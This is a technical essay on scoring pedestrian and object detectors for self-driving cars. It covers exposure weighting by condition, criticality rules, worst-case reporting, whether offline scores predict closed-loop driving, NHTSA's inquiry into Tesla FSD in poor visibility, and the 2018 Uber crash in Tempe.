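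| Pedestrians missed by day | 1% | 2% |
| Pedestrians missed by night | 10% | 5% |
| Score on a test set that is 90% day | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Score in service that is half night | 5.5% | 3.5% |

A wins on the test set, but B misses far fewer pedestrians on the road. Neither detector changed between the last two rows. Both scores come from the same sum:

Score = Σₖ eₖ × mₖ

Here eₖ is the exposure to condition k, meaning the share of all pedestrians who appear in that condition, and mₖ is the detector's miss rate in that condition. The detector determines the miss rates, but the exposures depend on the choice of test data or, in service, on where and when the car drives. A score therefore describes a detector under a particular mix of conditions, and "A misses 1.9 per cent of pedestrians" is incomplete without that mix.

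If q is the share of pedestrians the car meets at night, A's score in per cent is 1 + 9q and B's is 2 + 3q. The two are equal when q is one sixth, so to choose between the detectors, a manufacturer needs to know only whether q is above or below that value. The share of pedestrians met at night can differ from the share of hours or miles driven at night. If a taxi spends half its hours driving at night but meets five times as many pedestrians per hour by day, q is one sixth and both detectors score 2.5 per cent.

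The formula for expected cost adjusts for how often the car meets pedestrians, but it assumes that the detector misses the same share of them everywhere. That share also changes with operating conditions, so an evaluator has to split the results by condition before applying the formula.

Volk and colleagues' 2020 test found a small reversal in ranking, with RRC scoring higher than YOLOv3 on the simulated motorway but lower at the crossing. If a car met only those two scenes, YOLOv3 would have the higher average score once the crossing made up more than 56 per cent of the frames. The test used only one scene for each type of road, so this result is weak evidence about motorways in general.

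Distance can have the same effect. In Feifel and colleagues' comparison, FPN-ResNet-50 came last in the usual test but second for people in the foreground. The extent of the foreground depends on the braking distance, so the car's speed affects which pedestrians the ranking should be based on. In Guo and colleagues' test, MEGVII's planning score was much better at a standstill, so a recording with more red lights would improve its overall score.

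Weighting a score by exposure works the same way mathematically for groups of people as for kinds of weather, but it is harder to justify ethically. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of adults and 12 per cent of children. Its score is 2.5 per cent if 5 per cent of pedestrians are children, and 7 per cent outside a school where half are. If a detector is poor in the dark, everyone who walks at night shares the risk, and most of them also walk by day, when the risk is lower. A child faces the higher miss rate at every crossing. Weighting by exposure gives a small group little weight in the score, even though each child bears the full 12 per cent.

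### Computing the context object by object

Supporters of scores such as EPSM can reply that the scores already account for conditions, because they calculate each object's criticality from its distance and movement. This is a good reply when a condition changes how dangerous a miss is, as speed did in Badithela and colleagues' example.

Weighting by criticality doesn't help where a condition changes how often the detector misses. If every pedestrian in the example above had the same criticality and severity, the weighted score would rank A and B as the plain miss rate does, and the ranking would reverse at the same point. If an evaluator recorded too few pedestrians at night, weighting them can't make up for the shortage.

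The reply also depends on a formula being able to pick out the critical objects in all conditions. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *Criticality Metrics for Relevance Classification in Safety Evaluation of Object Detection*, tested this on the same 159 simulated DeepAccident crashes they used for EPSM. They applied each rule to the true positions and speeds and recorded the frames in which it marked as critical the vehicle that the car was about to hit.

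Some of the rules are familiar, such as time to collision and the RSS safety distances, which the 2020 Tübingen metric uses. The braking-distance rule marks anything within the car's own stopping distance plus 10 per cent. Time to accident (TTA) is an older measure from traffic research, and SACRED is a set of minimum distances for motorways derived from German traffic rules.

| Rule | Crashes with at least one mark | Frames marked | Average time from first mark to collision |
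|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision under 1 second | 97.7% | 17.1% | 1.1 s |
| Time to collision under 4 seconds | 97.7% | 34.6% | 2.6 s |
| RSS distances | 81.4 to 89.5% | 16.7 to 18.8% | 1.6 to 1.7 s |
| RSS or time to collision | 97.7% | 41.8% | 2.9 s |
| Braking distance | 95.3% | 58.3% | 4.0 s |
| TTA under 1.5 seconds | 100% | 97.6% | 5.7 s |
| SACRED | 100% | 97.9% | 5.7 s |
| TTA or SACRED | 100% | 100% | 5.7 s |

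The range for RSS comes from different settings for how far a vehicle may drift sideways. Time to collision does poorly partly because it is infinite when a car follows another at the same speed, even if the gap is only a few metres.

A low share of frames is less serious than it looks, because a vehicle that will hit the car in six seconds may not be critical yet. The 4-second rule first marked the other vehicle 2.6 seconds before the collision on average, which is more than the 2.2 seconds or so that a car at 50 km/h needs to brake to a stop. But in at least one crash the warning time was only 0.2 seconds. The RSS distances gave less time on average than the car needs to stop. The 2020 metric also predicts where all road users will be during the braking time, so it may find the dangerous object earlier than these figures suggest.

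The 100 per cent in the last row is much weaker evidence than it appears, because Gamerdinger and colleagues scored only the vehicle that was about to hit the car and did not report how often harmless objects were marked critical. A rule that marked every object critical in every frame would also reach 100 per cent. The combined rule marks a vehicle critical if either of its parts does, so combining rules can add any number of harmless vehicles without lowering the result.

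This combination seems to mark nearly every object as critical. The printed formula for TTA contains speeds but no distance. If both vehicles are doing 36 km/h, it gives about 1 second, below the threshold, whether they are 5 metres apart or 500. SACRED was meant to reduce the number of vehicles that a planner has to consider, but it removed only about 10 per cent of them. If a rule marks every object as equally critical, the weighted score becomes an ordinary miss rate. In the worst-case model of Bansal and colleagues, only 3.4 per cent of labelled objects could have hit the car, so such a rule would be wrong about nearly all of them.

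A fair test would also count the marks on vehicles that never came near the car. DeepAccident includes scenarios without accidents, which would suit this test.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. No whole number of crashes out of 159 gives 97.7 per cent, but 84 out of 86 does, and all the other published shares of crashes also fit 86. If there are 86 crashes and the 4,995 frames are a tenth of a second apart, the recordings average 5.7 seconds from first frame to last. That is the warning time in the bottom three rows, so those rules probably marked the other vehicle from the first frame of every recording. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 86 crashes is consistent with failure in up to 3.5 per cent of crashes. The paper's conclusion states that even the best rules missed the colliding vehicle in up to half of the frames, but in its results the figure for those rules is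 25 per cent or less.

Gamerdinger and colleagues concede that the right threshold depends heavily on the scenario and the planner. They also note that oncoming vehicles are irrelevant to safety when they are behind a motorway guardrail, but not on a road without a barrier. SACRED is for motorways, and SURE-VAL, a related set of rules, is for towns. An evaluator therefore has to know the operating conditions to choose a formula, even though the formula is meant to account for them.

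### Reweighting by expected exposure

The simplest correction is to weight the result for each condition by its expected exposure, as in the scores for half-night service above. This requires no further testing if the evaluator has recorded the results for each condition separately, and it suits a manufacturer choosing a detector for a known service.

However, the correction uses the data inefficiently. Suppose the test contains 9,000 independent pedestrians by day and 1,000 by night. Reweighted to half night, A's score is 5.5 per cent, with a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A test split evenly between day and night would have reached the same margin with about 2,200 pedestrians instead of 10,000. The most efficient split for estimating this score would be about three night pedestrians for every daytime one, because the night result is more uncertain.

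Reweighting also requires knowing the exposures, which change. If a taxi company extended its hours or opened in a city with long winter nights, the old score would be out of date even though the software had not changed. And if the test contained no fog, there is no miss rate for fog to reweight.

### Reporting each condition

Publishing the separate results, 1 and 10 per cent for A and 2 and 5 per cent for B, lets readers weight them by their own exposure to each condition. The developers of A can also see that they need to improve its performance in darkness. Separate results can require less data than an average, even though each condition needs its own sample.

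A standard approximation gives the number of pedestrians needed per detector for an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between two miss rates:

n ≈ 7.85 × (m_A × (1 − m_A) + m_B × (1 − m_B)) / (m_A − m_B)²

| Comparison | Miss rates of A and B | Pedestrians needed |
|---|---|---|
| By day | 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| By night | 10% and 5% | about 430 |
| Average of 90% day and 10% night | 1.9% and 2.3% | about 20,000 |

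Because A is better by day and B by night, the average cancels most of the difference, and a small difference takes a very large sample to confirm. An evaluator with 3,000 pedestrians could establish that the detectors have opposite strengths, but would probably find no significant difference between their averages. (The formula assumes a separate sample for each detector. Running both on the same recording usually reduces the number.)

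The advantage disappears as the number of conditions grows. Three levels of light, four kinds of weather and three ranges of speed make 36 combinations. By the rule of three, showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians in each combination requires testing it on at least 300 independent pedestrians per combination, or 10,800 in all, without a single miss. Collecting that total is feasible, but 300 pedestrians in fog at night beside a fast road would be hard to find.

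### Reporting the worst condition

An evaluator can also make the highest miss rate the score, which gives 10 per cent for A and 5 per cent for B. Its great merit is that it needs no exposures. A weighted average can never exceed its largest part:

Σₖ eₖ × mₖ ≤ max(mₖ)

B will therefore miss at most 5 per cent of pedestrians in any mix of day and night, as long as its day and night miss rates do not change. For deciding on a release, this guarantee is more useful than an average for one particular mix.

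The guarantee covers only the conditions the evaluator tested, as the evaluator defined them. B's 5 per cent at night could be an average of 3.5 per cent on lit streets and 18.5 per cent on unlit ones, if a tenth of the pedestrians were on unlit streets. In a district without street lamps, B would then be far worse than its supposed worst case. Dividing night into lit and unlit would reveal this, but each half would need a large enough sample.

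Small samples also make a detector's worst result look worse than it is. If a detector's true miss rate for pedestrians is 5 per cent in each of 20 conditions, and the test has 100 pedestrians per condition, the worst measured rate will on average be about 9 per cent, by chance. With 1,000 per condition, it will be a little over 6 per cent. A manufacturer that tests many conditions with small samples will therefore look worse than one that tests a few with large samples, even if their detectors are equally good.

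Using the upper confidence limit instead of the measured rate gives manufacturers a reason to collect more data. It can also change which condition ranks worst. In Salay and colleagues' test of PointPillars, ordinary scenes were worst by the measured rate, but crowded scenes were worst by the upper limit because their sample was small.

A detector's score in its worst condition is a poor basis for ranking if the car will hardly ever drive in that condition. Results in snow, for example, shouldn't decide which detector is chosen for cars in Phoenix. The manufacturer can instead exclude snow from the operational design domain, but then the car or its driver has to recognise when it is snowing.

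### Tesla's driving software in glare and fog

US regulators are examining a failure of this kind in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver assistance system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began to abandon radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it closed that investigation and opened an engineering analysis, in two documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

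The alleged defect is that Tesla's FSD software fails to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

This combination matters for any plan to release a detector only for certain conditions. Suppose a detector misses the vehicle ahead in 10 per cent of foggy approaches, and the warning software overlooks the fog in 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, both occur in 1 per cent of approaches. If the same fog causes both failures because the detector and the software share cameras, both could occur in as many as 10 per cent. NHTSA's cases show that the two failures do occur together, but not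 how often, because the agency looked only at crashes.

An average would make the problem almost invisible, because nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is fewer than three per million. The relevant rate would be crashes per mile driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust, but neither the crash count nor the mileage for those conditions is available. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla of 2 July, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

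The letter also quotes public statements and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla says its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and concludes that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario. That would be over 200 million miles a day, but the total doesn't show how many were driven in fog, or how many with FSD switched on. In another, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk writes that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

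NHTSA asks Tesla for something close to a report of the system's performance by condition. It requests the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, the greatest at which it can classify one, and the accuracy of its speed measurements, each separately for clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. Where a condition varies in severity, Tesla has to supply details such as the density of the fog. For the software that recognises poor visibility, NHTSA asks for hits, misses and false alarms, and for the number of examples of fog, glare and dust in the software's training and test data. It also asks whether changes that reduced needless braking led to more misses.

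The choice of categories matters here too, because the investigation might not cover a detector like A, whose weakness is ordinary darkness. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", and notes that wipers may deal with ordinary rain and headlights with darkness.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

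Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including the one about needless braking. The figures for fog, smoke and glare were still due on 12 August. NHTSA raises concerns in these documents but does not conclude that a defect exists. If the agency finds a safety defect and Tesla issues no recall, a panel would decide whether to force one, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

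## Whether a detector's score predicts how the car drives

Even a score weighted for the right mix of conditions comes from offline evaluation, which uses recorded data, so the detector's output cannot change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the car acts on that output, so if the detector finds a pedestrian late, the car brakes late and may hit her. Closed-loop tests take far longer, so most researchers publish only offline scores and assume that a detector with a better score would also make the car drive better.

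### Sixteen detectors in one simulated car

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a detector's score predicts how the car drives, using the driving simulator CARLA. They trained eight lidar detector designs and saved a version of each after 36 and 72 hours of training. They then used each of the 16 versions to drive a simulated car along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic.

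The rest of the car's software stayed the same. A tracker followed the objects and estimated their speed, and a neural network called PlanT planned the path. The simulator supplied the lanes and traffic lights directly, so the car could not misread them.

The number of collisions and CARLA's driving score both describe how well the car drove. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that falls with each collision or traffic violation. A car that completes 80 per cent of a route with a factor of 0.5 scores 40. An overly cautious car may avoid collisions but still score badly because it doesn't get far.

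The researchers recorded the true objects and the detectors' output during these drives and calculated five offline scores from the recordings. The table shows how strongly each score correlates with the driving results, from 0 (no correlation) to 1 (perfect correlation), ignoring minus signs.

| Offline score | What it measures | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
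| nuScenes detection score | Average precision and the accuracy of matched boxes | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | Precision and recall, with an IoU of at least 0.7 for a match | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement error | Mean distance between the paths planned from the true and the reported objects | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average orientation similarity | Average precision, with hits weighted by how accurate their direction is | 0.742 | 0.894 |
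| Final displacement error | Distance between the ends of the two planned paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

A correlation is easier to judge as a success rate. If both figures follow a normal distribution, the detector with the better offline score also drives better in this share of random pairs:

Share = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For the driving score, choosing by the nuScenes detection score would be correct about 82 per cent of the time, and choosing by average precision about 80 per cent. Choosing at random would be correct 50 per cent of the time. Both scores are therefore useful guides, and the nuScenes score gives two or three more correct choices in every 100.

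The nuScenes score is a weighted sum, which in this study combined average precision with four accuracy terms, for position, size, direction and speed. It matches boxes by the distance between their centres, in this case up to 1 metre. When Schreier and colleagues removed the four accuracy terms, the correlation with the driving score was 0.82, still slightly higher than that of ordinary average precision. They take this as a sign that centre distance is the better matching rule. A planner can probably cope with a car placed slightly too far forward, which the 0.7 rule may count as an error.

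None of these weights reflects danger, so the researchers also tested one that does. They weighted average precision by the inverse of distance, so that a car 10 metres away counts five times as much as one 50 metres away. The correlation with collisions rose from 0.903 to 0.955, but the correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that this weighting rewards detectors that make the car drive defensively, which means it completes less of its route. The result supports the idea behind safety scores, since even a crude safety weight predicted collisions better, but the best score depends on which driving result matters most.

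The two displacement errors were the worst predictors of collisions. The test should have favoured them, because the same planner produced the paths they compared and drove the car. One likely reason is that, like PKL, they measure how far a plan changes but not how dangerous the change is. Schreier and colleagues therefore warn against relying on planner-based scores alone. They did not test PKL itself or Li and Yang's utility-based score.

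### What 16 detectors and one planner can establish

With 16 detectors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, and the interval for average precision runs from 0.51 to 0.93. The study is good evidence that offline scores predict driving performance to some degree, but weak evidence that the nuScenes score predicts it better than average precision does. Even for collisions, where the gap between average precision and the average displacement error looks large, the intervals overlap (0.74 to 0.97 and 0.44 to 0.92). Testing the difference between two correlations directly would be somewhat more sensitive than comparing their intervals, because both scores are calculated for the same detectors.

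The true uncertainty is probably greater, because two copies of one design are likely to make similar errors. If each pair counted as a single detector, the interval for the nuScenes score would be 0.37 to 0.97.

The half-trained copies also widen the range of quality, which tends to raise the correlation. A standard formula estimates the correlation r′ within a narrower group, whose scores are only k times as spread out:

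r′ = r × k / √(1 − r² + r² × k²)

If the detectors' scores are half as spread out, the correlation falls from 0.852 to 0.63, and the car drives better with the better-scoring detector in 72 per cent of pairs. With a quarter of the spread, the correlation is 0.38 and the share of pairs is 62 per cent. A manufacturer choosing among three good detectors is comparing scores that are this close together.

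Other features of the test also made a close link between offline scores and driving more likely. The offline scores came from the same drives as the driving results, whereas most offline scores come from other roads and traffic. The planner received only objects that the tracker had followed for four frames in a row, so a false alarm in a single frame could not make the car brake. A planner that reacts faster might drive worse with the same detector. Schreier and colleagues list the use of a single planner and the simplicity of CARLA's driving score as main limitations of their study.

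### Choosing among close competitors

The same loss of agreement in a narrower group appeared when Guo and colleagues rescored the nuScenes challenge entries with PKL. PKL and mAP ranked the entries similarly overall, but much less so among the good ones. Nobody put those entries in a car and let them drive, so the rescoring can't settle which ranking is right. The results for rain and night show how far the two measures can diverge (a lower PKL is better):

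| | MEGVII mAP | MEGVII PKL | MonoDIS mAP | MonoDIS PKL | Noah mAP | Noah PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Rain | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.28 | 2.52 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| Night | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.22 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

In rain, both measures get worse. At night, all three detectors do much worse on mAP, yet their PKL improves. Guo and colleagues suggest that night scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians, which makes planning easier. In crowded scenes the opposite happens. Noah's mAP rises from 0.48 with up to 10 objects to 0.77 with 111 to 120, while its PKL worsens from 0.12 to 1.44. Driving at night may well be easier on average, as the PKL scores indicate, but a detector that misses a person crossing a dark road still puts that person in danger.

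Researchers sometimes use PKL as if it measured driving. In *Better and safer autonomous driving with predicted object relevance*, Ceccarelli and Montecchi removed detections that their criticality formula rated as unimportant and passed the rest to the planner. This improved PKL, which supports their view that planners benefit from knowing which objects matter. But PKL is also an offline score, and the car never carried out the resulting plan.

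*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (April 2026) compares detectors' scores with collision rates. Its safety measure checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car, and whether the box is no farther away than the object. It doesn't penalise a box that is too large or too close, because that error only makes the car more careful. In closed-loop simulations from an earlier study by the same group, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for the nuScenes detection score, and 0.925 for the average of the nuScenes score and the safety measure. The paper doesn't report how many detectors these figures are based on, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between them is due to chance.

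The group then changed the training of SparseDrive, a network that learns detection and planning together. They added a loss that gives more weight to covering the side of an object nearest the car, in a weaker and a stronger version, and trained each variant ten times:

| | nuScenes detection score | Overlap weighted towards the near side | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 52.43% | 42.46% | 0.111% |
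| Weaker weighting | 51.68% | 43.15% | 0.086% |
| Stronger weighting | 51.46% | 43.25% | 0.078% |

The collision rate fell by 30 per cent while the nuScenes score got slightly worse. Choosing among the three variants by nuScenes score would have selected the one with the most collisions, whereas the safety measure ranks them correctly by collision rate. The nuScenes score fails only among these close variants. It does separate them from an earlier network, UniAD, which is clearly worse, with a nuScenes score of 49.80 per cent and a collision rate of 0.610 per cent.

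These collisions, however, are conflicts between a planned path and the traffic recorded in nuScenes, and no car drove the path, even in simulation. If the rates are shares of the roughly 6,000 labelled frames in the nuScenes validation set, the stronger weighting cut collisions from about seven to five per training run. Ten runs make the drop more credible, but if all of them used the same frames, a few unusual scenes could account for it.

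The paper also tries to turn a better detection score into a number of accidents. It estimates that a junction with automated cars has 5.48 collisions a year, and asks how many would remain if the cars also received data from roadside sensors, which raised a safety-weighted mAP by 7.5 points. It assumes a correlation of 0.8 between score and collisions and a typical spread of 5 points between detectors:

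Collisions avoided = 0.8 × √5.48 / 5 × 7.5 = 2.81

That would roughly halve the collisions. But √5.48 is the random variation in the yearly count, not how much detectors differ. The same calculation with collisions per decade starts from 54.8 and gives 8.9 fewer, a reduction of 16 per cent instead of 51. Because the result depends on the length of the period, it can't be a property of the detector. The paper describes its assumptions as strong and recommends closed-loop simulation and field studies. A high correlation shows that better scores tend to go with fewer collisions, but estimating how many fewer requires a slope measured from cars that actually drive.

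### Scoring whole driving programs offline

Offline scores predict driving less well for programs that turn sensor data directly into a path. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 versions of such a program on the CARLA benchmark that Schreier's group used. These programs have no separate detector to score, so the researchers compared each one's output with what an expert driver did. The best existing measure had a correlation of about 0.61 with the driving score, and two measures proposed in an earlier study had correlations of 0.56 and 0.22. Choosing the better driver by a measure with a correlation of 0.22 would be right in 57 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

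Aich and colleagues widened the range of quality among the programs by switching off 10 to 30 per cent of certain connections at random in some of them. A wider range normally raises a correlation, so a narrow range can't explain these low figures.

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) had already found that two programs with the same average error can drive very differently. One reason is that the average doesn't reflect the order of the errors. Suppose one car alternates between pointing 1 degree left and 1 degree right, while another always points 1 degree left. Both have an average error of 1 degree, but after 50 metres the second has drifted almost 0.9 metres sideways. It is then where the expert never drove, so the recordings don't show how the program would behave there. Codevilla and colleagues predicted driving better by measuring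 errors on images from side-facing cameras, perhaps because those images resemble the view from a car that has gone off course.

Aich and colleagues raised the correlation to 0.69 by giving more weight to errors in scenes where the network's output is uncertain. They measured uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and recording how much the output varied. When they used several separately trained networks instead, the correlation rose to 0.80. They also tested the weighting on a remote-controlled car in a pedestrian plaza, where a plain average error predicted the driving score better than the weighted one.

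Their result is compatible with the one for detectors, because Schreier's group kept the planner fixed and varied only the detector. But it weakens the case for judging a detector by its effect on a recorded plan, since in both studies the distance between planned paths was a mediocre predictor of how the car drove.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was doing about 70 km/h, and the nearest marked crossing was more than 100 metres away. The employee who was supposed to supervise the car was streaming a television programme on her phone. The final report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists what the software made of the pedestrian:

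| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stays, or along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
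| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. If an object kept the class "vehicle" or "bicycle" a little longer, the software predicted that it would move along its lane. The software therefore treated the woman as either standing still or moving along the next lane, although she was walking across the road the whole time.

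The designers had not included crossing the road away from a marked crossing among the goals the software could assign to pedestrians. The software could still have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right, the side she was walking towards. At 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact, and stopping in time would have required braking at slightly over 8 m/s², which exceeded the software's limit of 7 m/s².

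In such emergencies, the software suppressed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could not prevent the crash within its limits, and its designers had not allowed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, but the car hit her at 63 km/h.

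Cheng and colleagues' table gives false alarms the lowest rating. In this case, however, Uber expected its detector to raise false alarms and designed the braking to allow for them, which helped cause a death. A weight that measures only the direct effect of a false alarm omits this indirect effect.

A frame-by-frame confusion score would also rate the detector's other errors as fairly mild. Suppose an evaluator takes ten frames per second, or 56 in all, and divides the frames with alternating labels equally. The woman is then a vehicle in 14 frames, an unknown object in 19 and a bicycle in 23. She is a pedestrian in none of them, but she is also missed in none. The original table has no entry for a pedestrian reported as a bicycle or an unknown object, so suppose that every wrong label counts 2, like a pedestrian reported as a vehicle:

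| Detector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The one in the Uber car | 56 × 2 | 112 |
| One that never reports her | 56 × 4 | 224 |
| One that misses her for 2.8 seconds, then reports a pedestrian every time | 28 × 4 | 112 |

The Uber detector gets half the score of one that never detects the pedestrian, and the same score as the last detector in the table, which would have been much safer. The car was about 54 metres from the point of impact 2.8 seconds before the collision. It could have stopped in about 42 metres, even with the gradual build-up of braking that its software required, which would have left about 0.6 seconds to work out from the pedestrian's movement that she was crossing.

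Other scores are even more lenient. Geissler and colleagues' rule counts the 23 bicycle frames as harmless because it puts pedestrians and cyclists in the same vulnerable group. Bansal and colleagues' recall does not depend on class, so it would be perfect if the boxes covered her. The wrong labels would not affect PKL in its published form either.

The changes of class caused the damage, and they cannot be seen in a single frame. Volk and colleagues justified their 2020 metric partly by this crash. Its tracking score might have registered the changes, but EPSM no longer includes that score. A score calculated with Uber's own tracker and planner could also have revealed the problem, since the predicted path might have crossed the road if the label had been steady. This is a reason to use planner-based scores, despite their poor results in CARLA, if they are calculated with the car's own software.

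The harm caused by the detector's errors also depended on the car's emergency braking. Uber had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted system, partly because its radar might have interfered with Uber's, and the car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of her movements. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. It avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

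Uber also replayed the recorded sensor data through a version of its software from September 2018, which kept an object's previous positions when its class changed. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber stated that this version would have recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before. Uber had made other changes too, so the replay doesn't show how much keeping the positions would have helped on its own.

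### Scoring first, then driving

Offline scores work well for narrowing down a long list of detectors. In the CARLA study, they took about four minutes per detector to calculate, while a closed-loop test took three days on one graphics processor. A developer with 100 versions of a detector could score them all in under seven hours and then run closed-loop tests on only the best ten, which would take 30 days instead of 300. Average precision or the nuScenes score is probably good enough for the first step, and weighting by distance may help if collisions are the main concern. The last ten need closed-loop tests with the planner that will be used in service, because offline scores are least reliable for comparing detectors of similar quality.

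The evidence doesn't support using a score to approve a release. Each detector in the CARLA study drove only about 54 kilometres, so the correlations describe collisions common enough to occur in such a short test. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, or 900,000 kilometres if every trip covered the full 18-kilometre loop.
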